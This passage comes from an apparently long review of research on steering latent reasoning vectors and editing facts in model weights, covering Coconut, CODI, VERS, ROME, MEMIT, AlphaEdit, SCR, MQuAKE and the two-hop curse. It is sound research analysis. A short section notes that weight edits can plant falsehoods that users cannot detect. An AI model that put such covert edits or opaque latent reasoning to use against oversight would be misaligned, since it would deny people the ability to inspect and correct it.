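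Li and colleagues also found some evidence that latent reasoning stays open to influence. On yes-or-no questions, the model's output probabilities usually favoured one answer from an early step. But a probe could still detect support for the other answer in the hidden states, and this support did not clearly drop until the last step.

### Pushing latent steps towards the right answer

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make the strongest case that people can control hidden reasoning steps. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, examined the latent vectors, and used their findings to improve the models' answers without further training.

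Their structural probes compared latent vectors with the hidden states at the ends of matching written steps. The two sets had similar geometry. A linear map also turned a latent vector into a good approximation of the matching hidden state, raising cosine similarity by 0.61 over the unmapped vector.

The causal probes changed the vectors and recorded how often the answer flipped:

| Change | Answers flipped |
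|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early vector towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early vector one gradient step towards the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Transplant all latent vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that latent vectors are steerable, and the third and fourth rows support this. But these edits changed about twice as many answers as removing every latent vector did, so they probably add a new influence on the answer rather than correct a step the model was relying on.

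The last two rows support the opacity argument. Written reasoning transplanted from another problem nearly always changed the model's answer, whereas transplanted latent reasoning had little effect. Chang and colleagues interpret the latent transplants differently, as transferring a plan, because they shifted the model towards the donor problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. However, the shift was small and usually left the answer unchanged.

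The geometric probe is a small network trained to give each latent state a score, or "energy", that falls from the question to the answer. The energy fell at every step in 99% of runs. This is weaker evidence of orderly reasoning than it sounds, because the training rewarded that pattern, and a network could produce it by recognising each state's position in the sequence.

They then tested five edits based on these findings. One uses the linear map to rotate the last latent vectors towards their written counterparts. Two others target the second latent vector, $z_2$, because early vectors had the most effect. Of these, the first rotates $z_2$ towards a vector from the most similar training problem, and the second takes a gradient step,

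$$z_2' = z_2 - \eta\, \lVert z_2 \rVert \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. At the best setting, $\eta = 0.2$, this moves the vector by a fifth of its own length. The remaining two edits push hidden states towards the vectors of likely tokens or towards lower energy.

The table shows each model's accuracy without an edit and, in brackets, the largest gain in percentage points from any of the five edits. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer.

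| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Coconut | 50.4% (+1.8) | 14.1% (+1.4) | 68.5% (+1.2) | 75.5% (+1.3) |
| Qwen3-8B, CODI | 62.1% (+1.4) | 17.9% (+1.4) | 80.3% (+1.3) | 80.9% (+1.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Coconut | 44.8% (+1.6) | 12.2% (+1.3) | 63.2% (+1.2) | 71.4% (+1.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 60.7% (+1.5) | 14.5% (+1.4) | 76.4% (+1.4) | 76.3% (+1.2) |
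| Llama 3.2 3B, Coconut | 42.1% (+1.2) | 11.5% (+1.2) | 58.9% (+1.2) | 67.6% (+1.2) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 58.9% (+0.9) | 13.4% (+1.3) | 72.3% (+1.3) | 70.2% (+1.1) |

Every edit raised accuracy in every setting, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The gains are impressively consistent but small, since 1.8 points on GSM8K is about 24 of 1,319 problems. Chang and colleagues chose the strength of each edit using Qwen3-8B with Coconut, and the accuracies they report from that tuning are identical to their GSM8K test results. The GSM8K gains for that combination may therefore be somewhat inflated. They kept the same settings for the other models and tests, so those gains are less open to this objection.

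All five edits steer the hidden reasoning in a direction that comes from a learned map, a similar problem or a gradient. None involves finding a specific error in a latent vector, such as a 20 that should be a 30, and correcting it, so the person applying the edit need not know what the model got wrong. The gradient step also needs a target answer, and someone who already has the right answer has no need to repair the reasoning. The results refute the strongest form of the opacity argument, that hidden reasoning cannot be changed after training, but not premise 3, which only compares hidden reasoning with text.

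Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, moved the hidden states of latent and written reasoning by similar amounts and found that this changed the model's later text substantially less for latent reasoning. The latent vectors still contained identifiable information about the task. Huang and Qi suggest that the effect is lost when the model switches from latent steps back to text, because its output probabilities change abruptly at that point. If so, a person could successfully alter a latent step and still see little change in the answer.

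### Editing a description of a hidden state

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tried to let people edit a model's hidden states in words. Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B and used it in a four-step procedure to reduce how often the model checks its work.

1. **Describe.** At a paragraph break in the model's reasoning, the verbaliser writes a description $e$ of the hidden state $h$. Its last paragraph predicts what the model will write next, which might be an expression of doubt.
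2. **Edit.** Vitenko keeps the rest of the description and replaces the last paragraph with a fixed one. It predicts that the model will carry on with a sentence such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."
3. **Rebuild.** The reconstructor $R$ turns both the original description $e$ and the edited one $e'$ into vectors.
4. **Add the difference.** The difference between these vectors represents the edit, and Vitenko adds it to the hidden state:

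$$\delta = R(e') - R(e), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}.$$

Using the difference means that whatever the reconstructor gets wrong about both descriptions largely cancels out.

Single edits had at least part of the effect their wording implied. When the model was about to express doubt, it did so 96.5% of the time without an edit and 74.2% of the time after an edit with an instruction to continue. With a random vector of the same length, the rate was 94.1%. Before an ordinary paragraph, an edit with the prediction "Wait, let me double-check that" raised the rate of doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%.

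Vitenko then averaged the "continue" edits from 35 places in one solution and added the resulting direction at paragraph breaks in other problems, starting after the first 256 tokens. On 400 questions from the MATH test, this reduced token use by 30% to 35% for four Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points. On competition problems, the savings were smaller and accuracy fell by 3.2 to 7.0 points. For the three larger models, Vitenko had to translate the direction into each model's own vectors and tune its strength.

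Averaging the "double-check" edits over the same 35 places gave a direction that did not reliably make the model express more doubt. Reversing the "continue" direction did, and at a low strength it almost doubled the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The "double-check" direction was therefore not the opposite of the "continue" direction, even though the wording suggested it would be.

Attempts to remove only the useless checks also failed. Vitenko built a direction from checks that had left a correct answer unchanged, but it was nearly identical to one built from checks that had fixed an error. A probe could predict fairly well when a useful check was coming, scoring 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. But using the probe to switch off the steering at those moments preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random, and saved fewer tokens.

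At one of the 35 places, the edit steered the model without correcting its error. The model had calculated an area of 624, although the problem gave it as 288, and was about to write "But" and point out the contradiction. The edit replaced the prediction of doubt with an instruction to carry on. Correcting the error would have required finding and replacing the coordinate that led to 624.

VERS therefore only partly restores an editable text channel. A person can write a sentence and the model's behaviour tends to shift as the sentence describes, which nobody could achieve by typing numbers into a vector. But the autoencoder explained only about 30% of the variation in hidden states from reasoning, compared with 63% for web and chat text. The wording also mattered in ways a person could not foresee. Five paraphrases of the "continue" sentence produced directions with an average cosine similarity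 of only 0.75. Vitenko also did not test whether the descriptions were needed, or whether the reconstructor could have produced a similar direction from two handwritten sentences.

The Qwen3 models in these experiments also still write out their reasoning, so a user who wanted fewer checks could ask for fewer in the prompt. On GSM8K questions that the smallest model reliably solved, a prompt asking for concise solutions saved 37.0% of the tokens, compared with 42.9% for VERS, and reduced accuracy slightly less. A test of whether VERS restores control over silent reasoning would have to edit the description of a latent step, for example by changing "20" to "30", and see whether the answer changes to match. In the closest precedent, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme word in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse".

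### Replacing one intermediate result

The nearest thing to a repair is an experiment by Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* They trained a small, three-layer CODI model to process a row of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ by the rule

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\, x_t + 1 \pmod{50},$$

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

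Liang and Pan changed the second input so that the model worked with a wrong intermediate result. For instance, changing the 4 to a 6 turns the 13 into 19 and makes the answer 46. They then copied hidden states from the correct run into the faulty one. Copying the state after the second layer, at the marker before the first latent step, restored the right answer in every case. Copying at the first latent step restored about 80% of answers, at the second about 70%, and at later steps none.

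The logit lens could nevertheless read the intermediate result at all six latent steps. A person who corrected a wrong value at the fifth step would have been editing a copy that no longer affected the answer. The model carried the last input directly to the answer position, so nothing copied into the latent steps could correct a mistake about that input.

Longer problems left fewer intermediate results to correct, because from four rounds of calculation onwards only the last one or two were reliably readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier information the rule destroys. For example, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50 gives only five possible results, so a model can often predict the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest. When they replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, so that no step destroyed information, the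 model's accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result stopped being readable.

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tried to insert a different number into a model's hidden reasoning. In their example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 5 red balls and 13 in total. They wanted the model to continue as if she had 11 red balls left, which makes 19 in total. They took material from a second problem in which 11 red balls were left, and looked for the smallest part they had to copy.

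That part was in the model's cache, where every layer stores a key and a value for each position. The key governs how strongly later positions draw on that position, and the value is the content they receive. In one GPT-2 model trained with CODI, copying the values from the last three or more latent positions made 19 the most probable of four candidate answers at least 98% of the time. Copying them from only the last position did so 20% of the time. Copying only the keys or only the current hidden state had much less effect.

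The donor problem also had to match the whole calculation. Donors that shared only the intermediate quantity or only the final answer worked much less well, and Ding and colleagues conclude that the model has no reusable slot for the number of red balls. The method therefore loses most of its practical value as a correction, because inserting the 11 requires a run in which the model has already combined 11 and 8, and that run already gives the answer.

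In models with eight billion parameters, copying from the latent positions had no effect. Copying the stored representation of the question worked almost every time, so a person could change the quantity there but not in the latent steps. The mechanism also varied between training runs. When Ding and colleagues trained three more GPT-2 models with CODI, all were accurate, but copying values from the layers that had worked before succeeded in only 5% to 14% of cases. A developer who maps where one model stores its numbers may have to repeat the work after retraining it.

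Some evidence suggests that a latent reasoner can hold a number in a form that transfers more easily between problems. *CALR* (2026) describes a system that reasons in blocks of latent vectors. The test pairs two problems that have the same answer but different first intermediate results, then replaces a block in one with a block from the other. Suppose the original problem first reaches 30 and then adds 40 to get 70, while the donor problem first reaches 20 and also ends in 70. If the model uses the swapped block, it should calculate 20 + 40 and answer 60, which is the answer to neither problem.

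The substituted quantity affected the answer by changing the later blocks. When the researchers changed only what the system read at the end, without letting it regenerate those blocks, the expected answer appeared in 0.8% of cases. When the substituted block came from a donor with the same intermediate result but a different final answer, the system still answered the original problem correctly in 87.5% of cases in one set of problems and 82.5% in another, as often as when the original block was put back. This is close to what a correction needs, because the substitution carries over the quantity without the donor's answer. But the person making the correction still needs a donor that contains the right quantity, whereas in written reasoning they can type it.

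Researchers can sometimes find where a model stores a value, which would help them change it. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* that a small CODI model solving three-step problems keeps its two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six latent vectors. Liang and Pan's CODI model responded to changes only at the first two steps, so researchers have to find the location for each model and kind of problem.

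In the experiments of Liang and Pan, Ding and colleagues, and *CALR*, the researchers set up the difference themselves, rather than starting from a mistake the model had made unprompted, and they knew the value they wanted to insert. In practice, a person would first have to notice the mistake while the model was running. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a latent state that has lost part of the problem may look no different from a sound one, and that the loss may show up only as a later error.

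The model may also fail to respond to a correction of the question itself. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) measures how often latent reasoners change their answer when someone edits the facts in a problem. CODI scored only 0.038, where 1 would mean it always followed the change. Coconut followed such changes more often early in training, but its score fell by 42 percentage points over two stages in which its accuracy rose.

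Training can also teach a model to repair its own latent steps. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes randomly corrupting some of the model's stored values during training, so that the model has to detect and correct them before it continues. This makes long calculations more reliable without anyone reading the vectors. But the model might also undo a person's edit, as some models did with errors planted in their written reasoning, and the person would not see this happen in a latent step.

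## Editing a fact in the weights

A change to a latent step lasts for a single run, so correcting a mistake that a silent model keeps repeating means changing its weights. According to premise 4, corrections made this way often fail to carry through. The evidence supports this and also shows that many editing methods damage unrelated abilities as edits accumulate.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a standard example of the locate-then-edit approach, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, they gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they reran the noisy version, restoring one original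 hidden state at a time. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points.

Every Transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward parts had a peak effect of 6.6 points, and the attention parts only 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore treat a feed-forward layer in the middle of the model as a store of facts. The layer's last matrix, $W$, takes a key vector $k$, which identifies the subject, and returns a value vector $v = Wk$, which holds the information retrieved about that subject.

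To make GPT-2 XL believe that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, ROME needs a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$. It gets $k_*$ by running the model on Curie's name after 50 random snippets of text and averaging the keys. For $v_*$, it searches for a vector that makes the model answer "medicine" but changes its predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" as little as possible, so that he does not turn into something else altogether. If $K$ and $V$ hold the existing keys and values, the new matrix $\hat W$ should

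$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

This has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C = KK^\top$ records which keys are common, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.

The edit leaves all the model's other weights unchanged. It preserves the other facts in the edited matrix only approximately, because it changes the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a subject whose key has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with Curie's gets a tenth of the change meant for Curie.

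After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with a fellow physician and had invented the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before. Across 7,500 such false facts, the new answer became more probable than the old one in all but a few cases, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the original answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When the researchers instead fine-tuned one layer on the new fact, this figure fell to 40.4%.

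ROME changes one fact at a time and in one direction. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark doesn't teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues also did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. This is a serious gap for silent reasoning, because a model that gets 20 where it should get 30 may have a faulty procedure rather than a false fact about a named subject, and ROME has no obvious key under which to store the repair.

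### Other families of editors

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) sort editing methods into four families in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, three of which are described here. Locate-then-edit methods include ROME and two successors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT can write many facts at once and spreads them over several layers, while AlphaEdit allows only changes in directions that should leave existing knowledge intact. Meta-learning methods such as MEND train a second network to predict how the weights should change. Methods such as WISE keep the original weights and add new parameters for the new facts.

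External memory methods leave the model's weights unchanged and look up stored corrections when they are relevant to a question. GRACE stores replacement hidden states, while SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) stores ordinary sentences and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. SCR's corrections therefore persist as text, even if the model then reasons implicitly.

### Four measures of a good edit

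Researchers judge an edit by reliability, generalisation, locality and portability. The table applies these criteria to the Curie edit, using invented model answers.

| Measure | What should happen | Test question | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model gives the new answer to the edited question | What was Pierre Curie's area of work? | Medicine | 1 |
| Generalisation | It does so when the wording changes | In what field was Pierre Curie an expert? | Medicine | 1 |
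| Locality | Answers to unrelated questions stay the same | What was Robert Millikan's area of work? (Before: astronomy) | Medicine | 0 |
| Portability | Conclusions that depend on the fact change too | What did Marie Curie's husband work on? | Physics | 0 |

Reliability shows only that the editor changed something. Portability measures whether the change extends to facts that depend on the edited one, and locality measures whether unrelated facts stay the same. Generalisation is a weaker test than portability, since it tests only whether the model gives the new fact when the question is reworded.

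Edits that help a model reason with a new fact can also change its answers about other subjects. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to write the same fact into six layers of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J instead of one. Accuracy on two-hop questions that used the fact rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the share of similar subjects for which the model kept its original answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its text became much more repetitive.

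### What happens after many edits

Earlier studies often gave the edited model the correct answer's tokens during testing, which made edits look more successful than they were. Ren and colleagues had the models write their own answers and used another model to judge those answers. The judge's verdicts matched human ones in 96% of 250 cases. The researchers also made the edits one after another, as a developer maintaining a model would.

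The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after every fact from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions, was edited into the model. The unedited model scores only 14.3% on locality because the test apparently counts correct answers to unrelated questions, rather than answers that editing left unchanged.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
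| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The zeros mean that the models had stopped giving usable answers to anything. MEND reached that point within 10 edits. ROME's reliability dropped from 80% after one edit to 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. MEMIT's was still 71% after 500 edits but zero after 1,000.

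The portability column matters most for premise 4, and its figures are low even before damage from repeated edits accumulates. After a single edit, ROME and AlphaEdit both had reliability of at least 80% but portability of only about 10%. The edited models could usually repeat the new fact but seldom used it.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, could still reason after editing. Before any edits, it averaged 53.5% on five mathematics tests. With ROME, it scored 50.7% after 10 edits and zero after 100. With RECT, a variant of ROME that limits the size of each change, it scored 0.03% after 100 edits. With MEND, it scored zero after 10.

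AlphaEdit was the exception. After 100 edits the model still averaged 53.1%, and on three broader tests of science and general knowledge it lost only 1.4 points. This is hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the damage is largely independent of the editing method. But the edits themselves did not work well. The reasoning model gave the new answer to only 46% of the edited questions, sometimes because its reasoning led it to reject the edit.

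AlphaEdit is also fragile. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, its scores after a long sequence of edits were close to zero at both settings tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, a tenfold stronger penalty on the size of the changes raised its final reliability from 37% to 67%, but lowered its reliability on single edits from 87% to 65%. It also did poorly on events, where one piece of news changes several facts together. After a sequence of such edits, models edited with AlphaEdit answered 14% of the questions that depended on them, compared with 53% for SCR.

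SCR had the best average over the four measures for every model Ren and colleagues tested, in both single and sequential editing, but it did not have the best score on every measure. A stricter test of locality counted how many unrelated answers stayed the same word for word. After the full sequence of edits, GRACE preserved 100% of them, WISE 67%, SCR 46% and AlphaEdit 1.3%. Some of the changed wording may have been harmless, but GRACE was clearly the best at keeping a correction from affecting unrelated answers. It was also among the worst at applying a correction to reworded questions, because it detected very few of them.

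Three of the five researchers had proposed SCR in an earlier paper, so they had some interest in its success. They describe it as a reference point rather than a direct competitor. The comparison favours SCR in one respect, because it gives the model the new fact to read along with the question, while an edited model has to recall it.

### Why a small change might do so much damage

Ren and colleagues explain the damage by the uneven way in which hidden states vary. They collect the hidden states from one layer for $n = 100{,}000$ texts and find the directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ along which these vectors vary, from most to least. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and the typical size of a hidden state along it is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the hidden state by $c_k$ in that direction, the size of the shift relative to what is normal there is

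$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

The singular values of layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B range from 537.5 down to 0.00000716. Suppose an edit shifts the hidden state by 0.01 in both the strongest and the weakest direction. In the strongest, where the typical size is 1.7, $R_k$ is about 0.006 and the edit has little effect. In the weakest, $R_k$ is about 440,000, so later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training, at least in that direction. If successive edits all shift the hidden state in the same direction, the distortion after $T$ edits is $T$ times that of one.

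The argument assumes that hidden states are this uneven, that each edit is small, and that the directions stay fixed during editing. Ren and colleagues' measurements support the first assumption. The third soon fails because the weaker directions drift quickly. Ren and colleagues expect this drift to make the damage worse than the formula predicts. They present the theory as a testable hypothesis and accept that a large $R_k$ does not by itself mean that a model will fail.

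Their own data support several objections. The model may not use a direction in which hidden states hardly vary, in which case a huge relative change there would be harmless. At layer 20, the average $R_k$ after one AlphaEdit edit was 343, but nearly all of that comes from one direction, since the sum over the layer's 4,096 directions is almost exactly the largest single value, 1.4 million.

$R_k$ after one edit also does not predict which methods fail. It is almost identical for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit in most layers, although ROME ruins a model within 50 edits and AlphaEdit does not. MEND failed first, even though its $R_k$ exceeded 1 in at most 14 directions per edited layer, compared with more than 4,000 for the other three.

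Ren and colleagues find that as $R_k$ grows over a sequence of edits, reliability falls, with a rank correlation of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. But both quantities change as edits accumulate, so almost any growing damage would produce such a correlation. For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, which could easily be chance. The evidence that several editors collapse is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

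### Editors built for long sequences

Editing researchers can reply that the failures belong to particular methods. Ren and colleagues themselves say that better constraints might make weight editing work. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that use lifelong normalisation. For each edit, such an editor takes the hidden state going into the layer and the gradient at its output, joins them into one vector $z$, and rescales it:

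$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. The editor calculates the weight change from the rescaled vector.

In sequences of up to 20,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, removing this step made performance collapse. With it, the editors did better on the second half of a sequence when they had also made the first half than when they started in the middle. Ma and colleagues attribute this to increasingly accurate running estimates, and prove that under certain conditions the weight changes stay limited in size and become nearly perpendicular to one another. That would remove the worst case in Ren and colleagues' argument. If 10,000 changes of equal size all point the same way, their sum is 10,000 times as large as one change, but if they are perpendicular, it is only 100 times as large. The proof assumes that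 the gradients drift less and less as editing continues, which Ma and colleagues could check only indirectly.

Several other editors also last much longer than the ones in Ren and colleagues' tests. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that older methods, including AlphaEdit, lost nearly all their general language ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method kept most of it through 20,877. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that most methods fail after about 5,000 edits, while its own remains effective at 10,000. *HiEdit* (2026) keeps general scores close to the unedited model's after 20,000 edits. The method in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) preserves mathematics and coding ability better than ROME and MEMIT do over 10,000 edits, a result more directly relevant to reasoning.

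These papers mostly report that the new method holds up and competing methods don't, but they don't always agree on which competing methods fail. Ma and colleagues count UltraEdit and RLEdit among the resilient editors. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) finds that both decline sharply after 20,000 edits and often fail to store the new fact, while its own form of fine-tuning still works at 100,000.

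Together, the results make it unlikely that weight editing must destroy a model's other abilities. They are weaker evidence against premise 4, because the main tests in this work check whether the model repeats the new fact, recognises it when reworded and otherwise stays the same. *HiEdit*, for instance, reports five measures but not portability, so an editor could do well on all five and still leave the model unable to draw conclusions from the new fact.

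### A weight edit compared with a correction in text

The main advantage of editing the weights over storing corrections as text is that queries run faster. In Ren and colleagues' timings on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 corrected facts, a query took 0.83 seconds with AlphaEdit and 1.67 seconds with SCR, which searches its memory and processes a longer prompt. Each AlphaEdit edit took 14 seconds, while adding a sentence to SCR's memory took almost no time. At those rates, the time saved on queries makes up for the time spent on 100 edits after roughly 1,700 queries. A developer who internalised a model's reasoning to save time would lose some of that saving by correcting it through retrieval.

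Retrieval also gets worse as the memory grows. SCR's reliability fell from 97% with 10 stored facts to 84% with the full set. Using both methods together did not help, because the edits had made the model worse at using retrieved corrections. When Ren and colleagues gave the AlphaEdit model the same retrieved sentences after the full sequence of edits, its portability was 27%, compared with 46% for the unedited model with SCR.

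Anyone can undo a correction in text by deleting it, but undoing a weight edit depends on what the developer has kept. A developer with a saved copy of the old weights can restore them, but this also discards every later edit. A developer with a record of the exact change could subtract it instead, but any later edits were calculated with that change in place and might no longer work as intended.

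*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reversed up to 94% of edits without such records. The method removes the strongest components of the edited matrix, where edits tend to concentrate, so it undoes good edits as well as bad ones.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to undo only chosen edits. They give every entry in those strong components a scaling factor between 0 and 1, then train these factors until the model's answers about the chosen facts resemble those of a model without the components. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, 74% of the answers that should have survived did, compared with 21% when the researchers removed the components entirely. Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits are separable if there are not too many. The method also requires knowing which facts to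 reverse.

An edit to the weights is hard to detect because it leaves nothing for a reader to see. Correcting a written text changes a visible sentence, whereas a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL alters a matrix of about ten million numbers. The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) use hidden states and output probabilities to detect whether a given fact has been edited, and Youssef and colleagues could infer the new answer from the changed weights alone with up to 99% accuracy. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so a user who sees only the answer "medicine" cannot tell whether it came from training, a well-meant correction or a deliberate falsehood.

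## Why an edited fact is not used in silent reasoning

Suppose a model has learned that Lena Hart, an invented person, is a citizen of Portugal, and a developer edits her citizenship to Japan. The model now answers "Japan" when asked for her citizenship, but it still names the president of Portugal when asked to name her country's head of state without writing any steps.

If $r_1$ maps a person to their country and $r_2$ maps a country to its head of state, the edit changes $r_1(\text{Lena Hart})$ from Portugal to Japan, and $r_2(r_1(\text{Lena Hart}))$ should change too. The model can already name Japan's head of state, so it doesn't have to learn anything about Japan. Premise 4 depends largely on how often models fail to make this second change, and why.

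### Recalling a fact and using it

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the standard test for this failure, *MQuAKE*. They took chains of two to four linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped every chain with a fact that GPT-J could not recall. Then they replaced one or more facts in each chain with false ones. One pair of edits makes James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. A model that uses both edits should answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly.

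The table shows GPT-J's results when it had to answer without written steps.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 100% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% |

After being edited with MEMIT, GPT-J could recall every fact it needed for 91.3% of the chains, but it answered only 7.0% of the questions correctly. The result was similar for facts that had really changed between April 2021 and April 2023, such as the prime minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. After being edited with ROME, GPT-J could recall every new fact, but its multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3% to 0.3%.

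Editing made silent reasoning much worse, but the first row of the table shows that it was already poor. GPT-J could recall every fact in the unedited chains and had three attempts at each question, yet it still failed on nearly 60% of the questions.

### The two-hop curse

Because MQuAKE starts from real facts, some of that 40.5% may reflect shortcuts instead of reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) removed this possibility in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. The failure is called the two-hop curse, after the study's original title.

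The experiment used 693 made-up pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without written steps, so the models had plenty of practice at combining facts silently. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings, and were then tested on whether they could combine them.

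Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could combine them in writing. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. The two open models, whose probabilities could be measured, assigned the right answer about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two repairs on Llama 3 8B. One was to store the facts in the order the model needs them. A model runs through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace. They therefore trained the facts about spouses into layers 0 to 12 only, and the facts about birthplaces into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed near zero. They had reason to doubt that order was the whole problem, because facts scattered evenly over the layers would be in the right order about half the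 time, and the models' accuracy was far below half.

The other repair added a loss at layer 10 that trained the model to represent the bridge entity at the end of the phrase describing it. In one version, the hidden state had to predict the entity's name, and in another it had to resemble the name's input embedding. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Models did better than chance at silent reasoning when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt, and had some success when only one of the facts was new. To test the case with one new fact, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that invented people had links to real things, for instance that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions such as who created her favourite language. The model silently answered about 20% of these questions correctly,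 compared with 65% when the question named the real thing.

Lena Hart's case resembles this last experiment because the edit adds her citizenship to a model that already has information about Japan. Based on these figures, a developer could expect the edited model to draw some of the conclusions that depend on her citizenship, but fewer than a third of those it could draw if the question named Japan.

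### Hopping too late

Research on unedited models suggests one reason. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers in which models handle each hop. They copied a hidden state from a two-hop question into a second prompt, which made the model name and describe the entity that state represented. If the model named Japan, that would show it had found Lena Hart's country by the layer the state came from.

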